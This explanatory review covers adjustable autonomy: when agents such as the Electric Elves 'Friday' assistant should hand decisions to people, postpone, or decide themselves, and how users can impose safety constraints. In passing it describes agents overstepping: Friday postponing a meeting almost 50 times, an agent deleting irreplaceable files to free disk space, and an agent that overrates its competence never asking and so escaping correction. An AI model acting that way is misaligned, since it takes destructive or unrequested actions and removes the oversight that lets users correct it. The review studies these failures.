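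They predicted from such figures that the office would need several strategies, that Friday would have to switch between them as its user moved around, and that it should never use H. The prediction that different strategies suit different situations seems sound, since it follows from reply times that range from minutes to days. The case against H depends more on the choice of curve. A small research group's meeting cannot lose 60 million on a scale where a good decision is worth a few dozen. The figure is that large because the exponential runs for a long time. Scerri and colleagues say that they chose an exponential because a long delay is much worse than a short one and because it made the mathematics cleaner, and that a polynomial would also have worked.

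If the wait cost in the worked example is instead a polynomial, 0.1t², H is worth 5 and taking over after six minutes is worth about 6.5. The agent should still take back control, but leaving the user in control is no longer disastrous and is better than A.

### How people answer messages

The rule for taking over also depends on response times being memoryless. Scerri and colleagues considered this a reasonable approximation for users who move around during the day, but later research on email casts some doubt on it. Barabási (2005), in *The origin of bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, measured how long people took to reply to messages and found a heavy-tailed distribution, in which very long waits are far more common than in an exponential one. His model, in which a person does tasks in order of priority, reproduced the pattern because unimportant tasks can wait a very long time.

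Others dispute the exact shape of the distribution. *Log-normal statistics in e-mail communication patterns* (2006) tests a log-normal distribution against Barabási's power law and points out that the data show only who wrote to whom and when. A message that looks like a reply may therefore be about something else, and some of the supposed replies came within a second. But under either distribution, the chance of an answer in the next minute eventually falls as the wait goes on.

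This would change what the agent should do. Suppose the user's rate of answering starts at 0.2 per minute, as before, but declines as 1/(5 + t). Even with the linear wait cost, the agent should take over after seven minutes, because her rate has dropped to 1/12 and 6 × 1/12 equals the cost of 0.5 per minute. Under the memoryless model, it should wait forever. An agent that can't tell whether its user has seen the question is in a similar position, since a long silence makes it more likely that she hasn't.

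The memoryless assumption may still hold within one situation. *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication* (2009) attributes the heavy tail in the gaps between a person's emails to daily and weekly cycles of activity. Someone who answers at a fairly steady rate at her desk and not at all while asleep would produce long gaps in the combined record. Friday estimated separate reply times for different locations, which removes some of this variation but not the uncertainty about whether the user has noticed the message.

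### When buying time pays

The agent can also keep the user in control for longer by making it cheaper to wait. Suppose it makes a coordination change of value v at time Δ. If the decision comes at a later time t, the team has incurred a wait cost of

W(Δ) + W(t − v) − W(Δ − v)

and has also paid the price of the change. The first term is the cost up to the change. The other two are the cost from then on, as if the clock had gone back by v minutes.

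The original article prints different signs for these terms in its text and its table of formulas. The table has the consistent version, given above. Suppose the agent postpones a meeting by five minutes at minute five, and the user answers at minute eight. With the exponential cost, the table's version gives 3.48 + 1.46 = 4.94, compared with 10.02 if the agent had not postponed. The text's version gives 3.48 − 1.46 = 2.02, which is less than the team had already lost by minute five. This implies that each further minute of waiting made everyone better off.

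Scerri and colleagues' second lemma is that the agent should add a coordination change to a strategy if the change lowers the expected wait costs by more than the cost of making it. In practice, the agent may also respond to the lower wait costs by giving the user more time to decide, in which case the gain includes a higher chance that she makes the decision instead of the agent.

In the worked example, the user has been silent for five minutes and the agent would now take over. If it instead postpones the meeting by five minutes, the clock resets and the agent faces the original problem again, which was worth 5.86 with the best strategy and 4 if the agent decided at once. Postponing is therefore worthwhile if the loss from doing so is less than 1.86.

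The highest price worth paying depends on how quickly she tends to answer:

| Average reply time | Highest price worth paying for five more minutes |
|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0 |
| 10 minutes | 0.36 |
| 5 minutes | 1.86 |
| 2.5 minutes | 3.26 |
| 1 minute | 1.47 |
| 30 seconds | 0.61 |

A delay is most valuable at intermediate response probabilities. If the user takes 20 minutes on average, she probably won't answer in the extra five minutes, and the agent should make the decision itself even with the clock back at zero. If she takes 30 seconds, she will almost certainly answer soon anyway, so the delay only makes a few moments of waiting less harmful. Between these extremes, the extra time often determines whether the agent gets her answer. Scerri and colleagues found the same peak when they plotted the value of a delay in their own exponential model.

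Their figures for the office suggest that the useful range can be narrow. They compared HA with HDA, which adds a delay, for two kinds of meeting and three possible user locations. The delay helped in only one of the six cases, a small meeting with the user in her office, where it raised the expected utility only from 41.9 to 42.05. When the user was away from the department, the delay lowered the expected utility of a small meeting from 31.4 to 28.0.

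### How many delays

Longer strategies are not always better, even though they leave more options open. Scerri and colleagues show in their third lemma that no fixed number of delays is best for every problem. For each number, some combination of wait costs, response probabilities and qualities makes exactly that many delays optimal.

Suppose, in the worked example, that each five-minute postponement reduces utility by 1. Because this is less than 1.86, the agent should postpone when the user has been silent for five minutes. Five minutes later the clock is back where it was and the user's chance of answering hasn't changed, so by the same calculation the agent should postpone again, and keep postponing until she answers. Friday did much the same when it delayed a meeting almost 50 times.

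The result is different if the penalty grows with repeated delays. If it rises from 1 to 1.5 and then to 3 or more, the agent should postpone at most twice. If it stays at 1 for the first seven delays and then rises to 3, the best number of delays is seven. Scerri and colleagues considered a rising penalty realistic for meetings, because people get more irritated each time they have to change their plans.

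The number of delays is limited by their rising cost and can also be limited by their shrinking benefit. If wait costs accelerate, the first delay moves the team back to a time when those costs were growing slowly, so a second delay saves less. After the deadline, when wait costs have stopped growing, a delay saves nothing.

The length of each delay matters, as well as the number of delays. In the example of the meeting with the director, the agent's quality is −20. If the user takes an hour on average to answer on her handheld computer, then without a delay the agent should take over after less than two minutes, even though it decides so badly. Postponing the meeting by five minutes at that point is worth at most 1.2, because she is unlikely to answer in that time. Postponing it by an hour is worth up to 18.3. Scerri and colleagues make the same point about the strategy ADHADH, whose two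 coordination changes may cost more than a single larger one in ADH.

### What the model takes for granted

The model covers one isolated decision. Scerri and colleagues acknowledge that an agent usually has several decisions to make at once, and that handing many of them to the same user lowers the chance of a prompt answer to any of them. Agents also affect one another. If one person's agent is about to postpone a meeting, another person's agent could wait for that change instead of interrupting its own user.

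Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, drop this assumption. They cite the 2002 model as earlier work on transfers of control that an agent can revise, and study several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and can answer one question per period. Each agent is missing a piece of information. It can ask the person, search the records, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. It can keep searching after asking, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer first.

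They prove that one can't rank the questions by looking at each task separately. In their example, one task loses 4 for every period it remains unfinished, and its agent has a 75 percent chance of finding the answer by itself. A second task loses only 1 per period, but its agent has just a 10 percent chance. With only these two tasks, the person should answer the urgent one first, which gives an expected total loss of 6.100, compared with 6.135 for the reverse order. If a third task arrives that loses 0.5 per period and that only the person can resolve, the person should start with the second task instead, for an expected loss of 7.36 rather than 7.65. The urgent task's agent will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves the person free for the new task.

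A rule such as p × (Q_H − Q_A) = W′(T) uses only facts about one decision, so it can't account for several tasks sharing one person. Wang and colleagues calculate how much this sharing adds to the cost of each pair of tasks, then sum these amounts. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the method's cost was on average within 0.07 percent of the best possible. Its cost was lower than that of a policy that ignores the sharing, by 2.3 percent with four tasks and 12.1 percent with 48. Treating decisions as isolated therefore does little harm in a small office, but more when one person oversees dozens of agents.

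The 2002 model also assumes that the agent knows the quality, response and cost functions. In the worked example with exponential costs, suppose the agent believes that its user answers in five minutes on average when she really takes 20. It will wait 4.6 minutes and get an expected utility of 2.6, whereas deciding at once would have given it 4. Overestimating the quality of its own decisions can do more damage. If the agent thinks its decisions are worth 9 when they are worth 4, it will never ask, so it won't get the answers that might have corrected it, which would be a serious flaw if the purpose of asking were oversight.

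Wang and colleagues also assume known probabilities, but they tested their method with wrong estimates. When it underestimated the person's availability by 20 percentage points, its average excess over the best possible cost rose from 0.10 to 0.74 percent, with a worst case of just over 10 percent. Such errors may therefore be tolerable on average. The test did not cover errors in an agent's view of its own competence, because every answer in their model is correct, whatever its source.

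Finally, Scerri and colleagues assume that everyone in the team is working towards the same joint activity. They measure the quality of the decision and the harm from waiting on a single scale for the whole team, and the agent maximises the total. Friday takes a decision back from its user when it estimates that doing so will leave her and her colleagues better off. The model doesn't cover a user who wants something different from the rest of the team, or an agent whose goal differs from theirs.

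## Computing a strategy, and what the experiments showed

The formulas for expected utility evaluate one strategy at a time and treat the user's location as fixed. Scerri and colleagues turned the model into an MDP so that Friday could switch strategies partway through as its user moved around.

### From a strategy to a policy

In the basic version, a state records who has control, whether that person has answered, and the time, which advances in steps towards the deadline. The process ends when somebody answers or the deadline arrives. At each step the agent can wait, make a coordination change, or transfer control to anyone able to decide, including itself. Waiting makes sense when, for example, the meeting is still hours away and the user will know more later.

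A transfer or a wait takes one time step, during which the person in control may answer. A coordination change takes no time and returns the wait cost to an earlier level. The agent loses the increase in wait cost at each step without a decision, incurs a penalty for each coordination change, and gains the quality of the decision when somebody makes it. The best transfer-of-control strategy is therefore the policy with the highest expected total.

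The article's table of transition probabilities contains an error. It uses the probability, calculated at the outset, that the user will answer in a particular minute, but the agent needs the probability given that she has not answered before then. If she takes five minutes on average, the table's formula puts the chance of an answer in the sixth minute at under 7 percent, but after five minutes of silence the chance is 18 percent. An agent that used the lower figure would stop waiting for her too soon.

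Because a postponement moves the clock back, one can't solve the problem by working backward from the end, as one can in the meeting example with three decision times. Value iteration instead starts with a guess at the value of every state, recalculates each value from those of the states that may follow, and repeats until the values settle.

Take the earlier example with the exponential wait cost, in steps of one minute. Without postponements, the agent should ask, wait four minutes and then decide, which is worth 5.67. (The continuous formula gave 5.86; the difference comes from the coarse steps.) Now suppose that after four minutes the agent can put the meeting back by four minutes at a price of 1. This returns it to the start, so postponing is worth 4.67, more than the 4 it would get by deciding. But then the start is itself worth more than 5.67, because a silent user no longer forces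 the agent to guess. The new value is 5.97, which makes postponing more attractive again, and so on:

| Postponements allowed | Value at the start |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.67 |
| 1 | 5.97 |
| 2 | 6.10 |
| 3 | 6.16 |
| no limit | 6.21 |

Nearly all the benefit comes from the first three postponements, even though the price never rises.

### A meeting in 2,800 states

For the office, the MDP also needed to represent what people expected. The state includes the original plan ("meet at 3:00"), the current plan ("meet at 3:15", after a postponement) and the agent's own forecast ("she'll be there at 3:30"). In the version for meetings, the reward is, in outline,

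R = value of the user's answer − λ₁ · (departure from the original plan) − λ₂ · (colleagues' waiting) + λ₃ · (value of the meeting) − λ₄ · (burden of asking)

where the λs are weights that the designer sets. The value of the meeting has one part that the team gets if the meeting takes place at all and another that it gets only if the user attends. The burden of asking depends on the channel.

Friday used its user's location, and estimates of how likely she was to move from, say, her office to the meeting room in the next few minutes, in place of a direct forecast of when she would arrive. Each meeting had 2,800 states, mainly because the researchers divided time so finely. They gave a fourth postponement an infinite penalty, so Friday could never delay a meeting more than three times. They also assumed that users' answers were always right.

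For one class of meetings, the resulting policy was to ask the user first. If she didn't answer, Friday might wait, and if her location still suggested that she would be late, it postponed the meeting by 15 minutes on its own. This sequence is HD in strategy notation, but Friday chose each action as it went instead of choosing HD at the outset. If the user had acted differently, the sequence would have been different.

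### Seven months in the office

Ten people in the research group used the new version heavily, with five to ten Fridays usually running at once. The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings, with fewer than 20 for some users and more than 250 for others. Most users had about half their meetings delayed, including regular meetings cancelled because somebody was travelling. For each user, Friday usually made at least half of these delays by itself.

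Agents settled five of the seven speaker auctions, and a person settled the other two in unusual circumstances, such as when there was a first-time visitor. In one auction, an agent assigned the talk to someone who had bid as willing but not capable. The results table lists all seven auctions under 2001, which is probably a misprint, since the deployment ran in 2000 and another table in the same article lists three of them under July and August 2000.

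Scerri and colleagues' main evidence of success is that Friday never repeated any of the four serious failures of the decision-tree version. The remaining mistakes were typically small, such as handing a decision to the user a few minutes too early. The researchers attribute the improvement to the reward function, which now counted the harm of a wrong cancellation and the nuisance of repeated postponements.

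This is encouraging, but the ban on a fourth postponement would have prevented a repeat of one of the four failures, the meeting postponed almost 50 times, under any policy. For the others, it would help to know how often the old version failed, but the article doesn't report this. Even with no serious failures in 700 meetings, the true rate could have been as high as about one in 230, since that rate would still give a 5 percent chance of seeing none.

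The users were the developers' own research group, who knew what Friday was meant to do and presumably wanted it to work. They sent very few emails about late meetings, but there was no comparable group without Friday to provide a baseline. It was also impossible to measure whether Friday's decisions were the best available, because the only standard was users' opinions, which Scerri and colleagues considered too subjective. They call the decisions reasonable, though not always optimal.

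Users changed their behaviour too. Some started arriving a minute or two early in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting, so part of Friday's record came from users adapting to the agent.

### Did Friday follow the strategies the model predicted?

Scerri and colleagues compared the MDP's choices with the mathematical model's in six situations where the user stayed in one place. The model's column below shows the best of the four simple strategies A, H, HA and HDA.

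| Meeting | User's location | Best in the model | What the MDP did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user takes part | Her office | HDA | DDHDA |
| Small, user takes part | Away from the department | HA | DDHA |
| Small, user takes part | The meeting place | HA | HA |
| Large, user only listens | Her office | HA | DDHA |
| Large, user only listens | Away from the department | A or HA | DDHA |
| Large, user only listens | The meeting place | HA | HA |

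They describe the match as exact, apart from a slight discrepancy in the first case, if you ignore the postponements at the start. That is a lot to ignore, since four of the six strategies begin with two postponements. They explain that Friday was delaying to learn more about where its user was going, which the simpler model leaves out. This is plausible for a small meeting that needs her, but it's harder to see why Friday should twice postpone a large meeting for an absent person who would only have listened. By the model's figures, a postponement after asking her would have cut the expected utility for the large meeting from 14.6 to 7.7.

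The general predictions held up best. Friday used different strategies in different situations, never left a decision with the user indefinitely, and eventually made the decision itself if she didn't answer.

The model also suggested that some decisions didn't need an MDP. The wait cost and the overall pattern of bids are about the same in every speaker auction, so one strategy should always work. The researchers replaced the auction MDP with three lines of code for HA and replayed the logs of three auctions. The MDP had closed them with 25, 14 and 29 percent of the time remaining, and the new code closed them with 26, 20 and 23 percent. The largest difference, six percentage points, is about six hours in a four-day auction.

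### Random teams

To test whether the office setting was a special case, Scerri and colleagues generated random groups of 3 to 25 decision makers. Each decision maker had a random decision quality and average response time. One agent in each group could always decide instantly, but worse than anyone else. Wait costs grew exponentially at a rate that varied by group. The cost and length of a postponement were also random.

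In about 70 percent of the groups, the best strategy had more than one transfer-of-control action. If wait costs grew very slowly, the best strategy was usually to give the decision to the best decision maker and leave it there. If they grew fast, the agent gave that person a brief chance to decide and then took over. Longer strategies, with several transfers and postponements, appeared mostly when wait costs grew at rates between these extremes, and usually had fewer than eight steps.

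The 70 percent depends on how the researchers drew the random numbers. Every group had an instant but inferior fallback and an exponential wait cost, both of which favour taking control back. With more groups whose wait costs grew slowly, the share would have been lower. The result shows that longer strategies can be useful outside the office, but not how often real teams need them.

### Why requests for input rise and then fall

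The researchers also varied the weights in the reward function and counted the states in which Friday's policy was to ask its user. They expected Friday to ask less as asking became more burdensome or answers took longer, and it did. But when they raised the penalty for postponing a meeting, the number of these states first rose and then fell. They say nobody had reported this pattern before.

A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose there is an even chance that the user needs a 15-minute postponement. A meeting she attends is worth 10 and one she misses is worth nothing. Postponing reduces the value by c, and asking her reduces it by 1. Postponing without asking is then worth 10 − c, and going ahead without asking is worth 5. If Friday asks, it postpones only when necessary, which is worth 9 − c/2. Friday should therefore postpone without asking if c is below 2, ask if c is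 between 2 and 8, and go ahead without asking if c is above 8. Her answer matters most in the middle range because an unnecessary postponement does little harm when c is small, and even a necessary one gains little or nothing when c is large.

The same rise and fall appeared when the researchers increased the weight on colleagues' time, but for a different reason. At a low weight, Friday can guess because a wrong guess that leaves colleagues waiting does little damage. A wrong guess does more damage at a high weight, but waiting for a reply does too much damage as well, so Friday still has to guess. An agent may therefore stop consulting people when its mistakes would be most harmful, if consulting them is harmful for the same reason.

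These graphs count states without weighting them by how often Friday would have been in them, so users would not necessarily have received the most questions where the number of asking states peaked. The graphs are more useful for checking how sensitive the policy is to the weights. Small changes to the weights that the office used for postponements, waiting and the value of the meeting made little difference to the policy. At other weights the policy could change abruptly, particularly when the researchers varied the value of holding the meeting without the user. A designer using different weights would therefore have to repeat the check.

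### Robots whose operator looks away

Scerri and colleagues also applied the model to data from Goodrich and colleagues (2001), who had measured how well remotely operated robots performed as their operator increasingly neglected them. Goodrich and colleagues compared four control systems. In the first, the operator drove the robot directly. In the second, the operator set waypoints and the robot worked out how to reach them. In the third, the operator could mark regions of interest and let the robot choose the waypoints. In the fourth, the robot acted on its own. The more autonomy a robot had, the less its performance declined with neglect.

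In the model, neglect is a slow response. Direct driving is strategy H with a wait cost that rises quickly, because the robot constantly needs input. Waypoints are also H, but their wait cost rises more slowly and their decision quality is slightly lower. Suppose driving is worth 10 minus 0.5 for each minute the operator takes to respond, waypoints are worth 9 minus 0.25 per minute, and full autonomy is always worth 4. Driving is best if the operator's average response time is under 4 minutes, waypoints are best from 4 to 20 minutes, and autonomy is best beyond that.

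Scerri and colleagues derived curves with the same general shape as the measured ones, but they did so after seeing the results, chose the parameters themselves and compared only the shapes. They also had to treat the third robot's ability to choose waypoints as a coordination change, which stretches a term they had introduced for things like postponing meetings. The comparison shows that the model can describe a quite different task, but not that it would have predicted the outcome.

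### Aircraft, assistants and cars

Two of the researchers next took transfer-of-control strategies from the office to teams of unmanned aircraft. In *Adjustable Autonomy in the Context of Coordination*, Scerri, Sycara and Tambe (2004) had many aircraft and few people. No central program could detect when the team needed human help, so they represented each coordination task as a separate role that software could examine. A small mobile program then carried a decision around the group, following a planned sequence of transfers, until a person answered or it decided by itself. The paper reports initial results.

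Other work dealt with what an agent can't observe. In an MDP, the agent always knows which state it is in, but Friday didn't know whether its user had noticed a question. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, replaces the known state with probabilities that the agent updates as it learns more. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the user has seen the question, and that if she has, she takes five minutes on average to answer. After five minutes of silence, the chance that she has seen it drops to 27 percent, and the chance of an answer in the next minute drops from 9 to 5 percent. A POMDP agent would take this into account and might try another channel.

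The drawback is the amount of computation, because the agent needs a plan for every combination of probabilities, not just for every state. In *Exploiting Belief Bounds*, Varakantham, Maheswaran and Tambe (2005) used the fact that an assistant's tasks progress over time to speed up two of the fastest exact methods about tenfold. In *Demonstration of Teamwork in Uncertain Domains using Hybrid BDI-POMDP Systems*, Gupta, Varakantham and colleagues later demonstrated personal assistants that combined POMDPs with programs built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions.

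Transferring control is more dangerous in a car. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein (2016), in *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems*, consider a vehicle that can drive itself only on some roads, such as well-mapped ones, and must hand control to its driver before it reaches any other road. Their system plans at two levels. At one level, a POMDP manages the handover second by second. It tracks the time remaining, the last message to the driver and the driver's probable state, which it infers from noisy sensors. It can send increasingly insistent messages or abort the handover, in which case the car pulls over.

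Solving the POMDP gives the probability that a handover will succeed in given circumstances, which the route planner then uses. If a distracted driver often needs more than 30 seconds to take over, the planner can choose a road that leaves more time before the car reaches its limit. In a full-length paper of the same title, Wray and colleagues tested the combined method on road data from ten cities. They also proved that it meets their main requirement, that whoever is in control can always act competently.

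This reverses Friday's arrangement, in which the agent decided when its user was silent, because a mediocre decision was usually better than none. A car on a road it can't drive has no mediocre decision available, so its sequence of messages has to end in a safe stop. The car model also assigns zero probability to any change of control that the plan didn't request, so it doesn't account for a driver grabbing the wheel, which happens in real cars.

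In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues compute plans for robots that explore places too complex or risky for them to handle alone. The plans distinguish requesting a supervisor's attention from transferring control, so a robot can alert the supervisor before it needs a decision.

### Learning how much autonomy to take

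All these methods need estimates of how good the agent's decisions are and how people will respond. In *Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (Basich, Svegliato and colleagues, 2020), the agent learns some of this from experience. For each action in each situation, it chooses among four levels of autonomy, from lowest to highest: a person does the job, the agent asks for approval before acting, the agent acts while a person watches and can override it, or the agent acts unsupervised. It learns from approvals, refusals and overrides how people are likely to respond, and it chooses the level with the lowest expected cost, including the burden on the person.

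An agent that raises its own autonomy by trial and error could do harm while it learns. Basich and colleagues therefore require the agent to get a person's permission before it tries a level of autonomy that its current rules forbid. They prove that the agent will eventually settle on the best level for every situation if it keeps encountering every situation, people's responses are consistent and eventually stable, and people are willing to approve each level along the way.

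The experiments used a simulated campus delivery robot that had to get through doors and cross roads. In its first run, the robot asked for approval for 46 percent of its actions. By the 150th, it never asked, taking 87.5 percent of its actions unsupervised and leaving the rest to a person. By then, after about 275 responses from the simulated person, it was using the best level of autonomy in nearly all the situations it could still meet on that route. When the start and destination changed every run, it needed about 450 runs and 375 responses to do equally well across the whole campus.

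In another simulation, a self-driving car had to pass an obstacle by using the oncoming lane. It could ask for permission before it pulled out, but not once it was in the lane, where stopping to wait for an answer would be dangerous. This restriction is the only way the experiments account for the time a person takes to respond. Otherwise every request gets an approval or a refusal, so the agent learns when it can act without people but doesn't learn what to do if nobody answers.

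The agent also learns people's view of its abilities, and that view may be mistaken. Basich and colleagues acknowledge that a person who underestimates the system will keep it at a lower level of autonomy than it could handle. Designers should worry more about people approving actions they ought to refuse, because the agent will then learn to stop asking. Basich and colleagues left experiments with real people to future work.

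Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2019), in *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots*, did test people, using a simpler method than an MDP. Operators steered a robot through tasks modelled on disaster response and could switch between driving it and letting it navigate by itself. In one version, software that monitored the robot's performance could also make the switch. In that version, people working with a simulated robot navigated better, did better on a second mental task and reported a lower workload. With a real robot, the operator and the software sometimes conflicted over control. Scerri and colleagues' model doesn't represent such conflicts, because its agent decides who has control and the person never contests the decision.

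### Back to personal assistants

Most recently, Mirsky and colleagues proposed transfer-of-control strategies for agents built on large language models. Such an agent would also record its outstanding commitments, so that when a step failed it would coordinate with the people affected rather than just call the language model again. They add that an agent that can predict how its behaviour affects future delegation should still respect the limits its user has chosen, a useful warning for any system that learns to earn more autonomy.

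Mirsky and colleagues report no experiments for their proposal, and the office MDP would not transfer directly to it. They want the models to cover uncertain results from software tools, permissions, and whether an action can be undone, as well as whether a person is available. 2,800 states were enough for Friday because a meeting can be described by a time, a place and a few possible postponements. An agent with access to somebody's email and files faces situations that no designer can list in advance.

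## Safety constraints that users impose on an agent

Friday's policy was the best one for the weights and probabilities its designers had given it. A user might still want to rule something out, such as a meeting at lunchtime, even if Friday calculated that it was the best choice. Researchers had already devised constraints of this kind for agents that knew everything about their surroundings, and the Electric Elves group adapted them for an agent that had to act under uncertainty.

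### Harm in a planner's terms

In Isaac Asimov's fiction, the First Law of Robotics forbids a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, letting one come to harm. Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, warned that society would reject autonomous agents without a credible way to make them safe. In one of their examples, a software agent told to bring disk use below 90 percent deletes irreplaceable documents that nobody had backed up.

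Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how to define harm formally, how an agent can avoid harm without an impractical amount of computation, what it should do when its goal conflicts with avoiding harm, and when it should stop a person from harming herself.

A utility function could in principle answer the first three, but Weld and Etzioni thought it would make planning too slow. A planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal, can normally stop at the first plan that works. With a utility function, it has to find the best plan, which in the worst case means examining every possible plan. Weld and Etzioni proposed two simpler rules instead.

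The first, *dont-disturb*, protects a condition C throughout a plan. For every instance of C, and for the state of the world after every step j,

if C was true at the start, then C is true after step j.

For the disk, C could be "this file is on tape or still exists". The rule doesn't require the agent to make C true where it was false. If the user wants Gore's files kept private and one of them is already readable, the agent may leave that one alone but must not expose any others. Such rules cannot contradict each other, because an agent that does nothing breaks none of them.

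When an action threatens a protected condition, the planner has four possible responses:

- **Disavow:** the harmful effect was already true at the start, so the action makes nothing worse.
- **Confront:** the effect occurs only in certain circumstances, and the planner makes sure that they don't arise.
- **Evade:** the planner satisfies the condition in another way, for example by copying the file to tape first.
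- **Refuse:** the planner drops the action and looks for a different one.

Deleting a document always removes it, and the document exists at the start, so the agent must either archive it first or find another way to free space. Checking an action takes time proportional to the number of its effects times the size of the rule.

The second rule, *restore*, lets a condition lapse during the plan but requires the agent to re-establish it by the end. An agent that uncompresses old mail files to search them should compress them again afterwards. Weld and Etzioni ranked the user's order above *restore* but below *dont-disturb*. The agent may therefore leave a file uncompressed if it can't carry out the order otherwise, but it must refuse an order to free disk space if the only way is to destroy documents.

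Weld and Etzioni had only a tentative answer to the fourth question. Extending the rules to other people would make the agent clean up after a user called Sam or stop Sam from deleting files. But the agent doesn't know what Sam is trying to do and might tidy up while Sam is still working. They conjectured that people would find such an agent extremely annoying. It might also neglect useful work because it would always be looking for dangers to prevent.

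The method assumes that the agent knows the initial state completely, that nothing else changes the world, and that every action has exactly the predicted effect. Weld and Etzioni considered weakening the first two assumptions the most important open problem. None of the three assumptions holds in an office. Friday didn't know exactly where its user was, other people moved meetings, and a question might go unanswered.

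### Four types of constraint

Pynadath and Tambe (2001) presented *Revisiting Asimov's First Law* as a reply to this call to arms. They argued that people who deal with agents want guarantees of safety, possibly beyond those provided by the division of control that the agent considers best. An agent that maximises expected utility will accept a small risk of almost anything if the likely gain is large enough. A safety constraint is a rule the user sets to forbid or require certain states or actions, regardless of the agent's utility estimates.

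There are four types. Each concerns the probability that an agent following its policy from its present state will ever reach a certain state, or will ever reach it and take a certain action there:

| Constraint | Condition on the policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden state | probability 0 of ever reaching the state | the meeting is at noon |
| Forbidden action | probability 0 of reaching the state and taking the action there | deciding without the user when she is in her office |
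| Required state | probability 1 of eventually reaching the state | the meeting has taken place |
| Required action | probability 1 of eventually reaching the state and taking the action there | asking the user before the meeting starts |

The examples of forbidden states and actions come from Electric Elves, where some users banned rescheduling to lunchtime and some banned autonomous decisions in certain situations. Users entered constraints through a form by choosing values for features such as the meeting time, so they didn't need to know about MDPs. Under one constraint, if Friday had already told colleagues whether its user would attend a meeting, it had to ask her before doing anything else in the last five minutes before the meeting.

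Scerri and colleagues also used constraints to give Friday information that a user may have about herself but the designer lacks, for instance that she always answers when she is in her office. A constraint conveys this immediately, whereas she is unlikely to be able to express it as a transition probability, and Friday might need a very large number of interactions to learn it.

These two uses can diverge. Forcing Friday to ask the user when she is in her office does little harm if she really does always answer there, but if she is wrong about herself, the constraint keeps Friday from taking back control when it should. In the earlier example with exponential wait costs, forbidding Friday to decide within the first ten minutes would eliminate almost all the benefit of asking her, and a permanent ban would bring back strategy H.

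### How a prohibition spreads backward

Forbidding a state also restricts what the agent may do much earlier. Suppose a meeting is due at 11:30, the user is late, and she has forbidden meetings at noon. Friday can cancel the meeting, which is worth 4, or postpone it to 11:45. If it postpones, the user has a 95 percent chance of arriving in time, which would make the meeting worth 10. If she is still missing at 11:45, Friday can only postpone again, to noon, and a noon meeting is worth nothing.

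Without the ban, postponing to 11:45 is worth 0.95 × 10 = 9.5, so Friday should do it. With the ban, the algorithm first works out which states are forbidden, using the rule

F(s) is true if s itself is banned, or if every action in s is either banned or could lead to a state s′ where F(s′) is true.

It applies the rule repeatedly until nothing changes:

1. The noon meeting is forbidden, because the user's ban names it.
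2. The state at 11:45 with the user missing is forbidden, because its only action leads to the noon meeting.
3. Postponing at 11:30 is forbidden, because it has a 5 percent chance of leading to that state. Cancelling is still allowed, so the state at 11:30 is not forbidden and the prohibition spreads no further.

Friday therefore cancels at 11:30, although the user's ban covered only noon. This reduces the expected utility from 9.5 to 4. Friday would also cancel if the chance of ending up at noon were one in a million.

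Unlike a constraint, a large penalty would not by itself guarantee that Friday never risks a noon meeting. If a noon meeting were worth −1,000, Friday would still postpone whenever the chance of reaching noon was below about 0.6 percent. To set a penalty large enough for a guarantee, the user would have to know in advance what probabilities Friday would face.

The ban would reduce the policy's value much less if Friday could also cancel at 11:45. Cancelling then would be worth only 1, because people would already have gathered. But the ban would then rule out only the second postponement, not the state at 11:45, and postponing at 11:30 would be worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 1 = 9.55. Adding this option would raise the policy's value from 4 to 9.55, even though Friday would rarely use it and it is worth little when used. A designer who expects users to add bans should therefore give the agent a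 harmless exit from as many states as possible.

Requirements also spread backward, but by a stricter test. An action meets a requirement if it does so directly or if every state that might follow it meets the requirement. Suppose the user also requires that the meeting take place at some time today. In the original example, with no way to cancel at 11:45, postponing meets this requirement because both branches end in a meeting. But the ban on noon allows only cancelling, which does not meet the requirement.

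The algorithm settles such conflicts by a fixed order of priority. It records three things for each state: whether the state is forbidden, which requirements the policy is sure to meet, and the expected utility. It ranks policies first by whether they avoid forbidden states, then by how many requirements they meet, and last by expected utility. Friday therefore cancels the meeting and breaks the requirement. Since the algorithm has recorded that the requirement is not met, Friday can notify the user that her constraints conflict. Scerri and colleagues point out that a designer could put requirements first instead. Their order doesn't determine which of two incompatible requirements the agent should meet when it could meet either one.

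The agent considers utility only after the constraints, so the computation can run in two stages. The first marks the forbidden states and actions, and the second runs ordinary value iteration on the rest. Scerri and colleagues show that adding constraints multiplies the time per round by at most the number of constraints.

They also prove that the algorithm is correct. For bans, the proof sorts states by the fewest steps in which the agent could break one. The algorithm first marks states that break a ban immediately, then states one step away, and so on. States from which the agent can never break a ban stay unmarked, because every state that can follow them is also unmarked. Under the model, an agent that starts in an unmarked state and follows the policy therefore has no chance of breaking a ban.

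The proof for requirements is similar, but loops complicate it. Suppose the user has a one-in-five chance of answering in any minute and nothing else ends the wait. She will eventually answer with probability 1, but no fixed number of minutes guarantees an answer. Scerri and colleagues chose to count this as failing the requirement, which makes the algorithm stricter than the definition in the table. A user can therefore require Friday to ask her, but in a model like this one she can't require Friday to get her answer.

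### Ten constraints from real users

To measure how constraints affect planning, Scerri and colleagues pooled the constraints of all the Electric Elves users, which gave ten distinct ones. They added these one at a time to the MDP for meetings, in five different orders. They also made three larger versions of the MDP by dividing time more finely.

| | No constraints | All ten constraints |
|---|---|---|
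| States to consider | 2,760 | 1,580 |
| Average actions available per state | 3.289 | 2.476 |

The ten constraints removed 1,180 states, or 43 percent of the total. The number of possible policies had about half as many digits as before, but it was still enormous. No single user was able or willing to supply ten constraints, so users could not have replaced the MDP by writing rules.

Planning became faster because value iteration had fewer states and actions to process. Total planning time, including the time spent on the constraints, fell by 28 percent for the original MDP and by 53 percent for the largest version, which had 4,400 states. Weld and Etzioni had expected that ruling out actions might speed up a planner in some cases and, in others, force it to search much further for a safe plan. An MDP with a fixed list of states avoids the second problem because removing states can only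 shorten the list.

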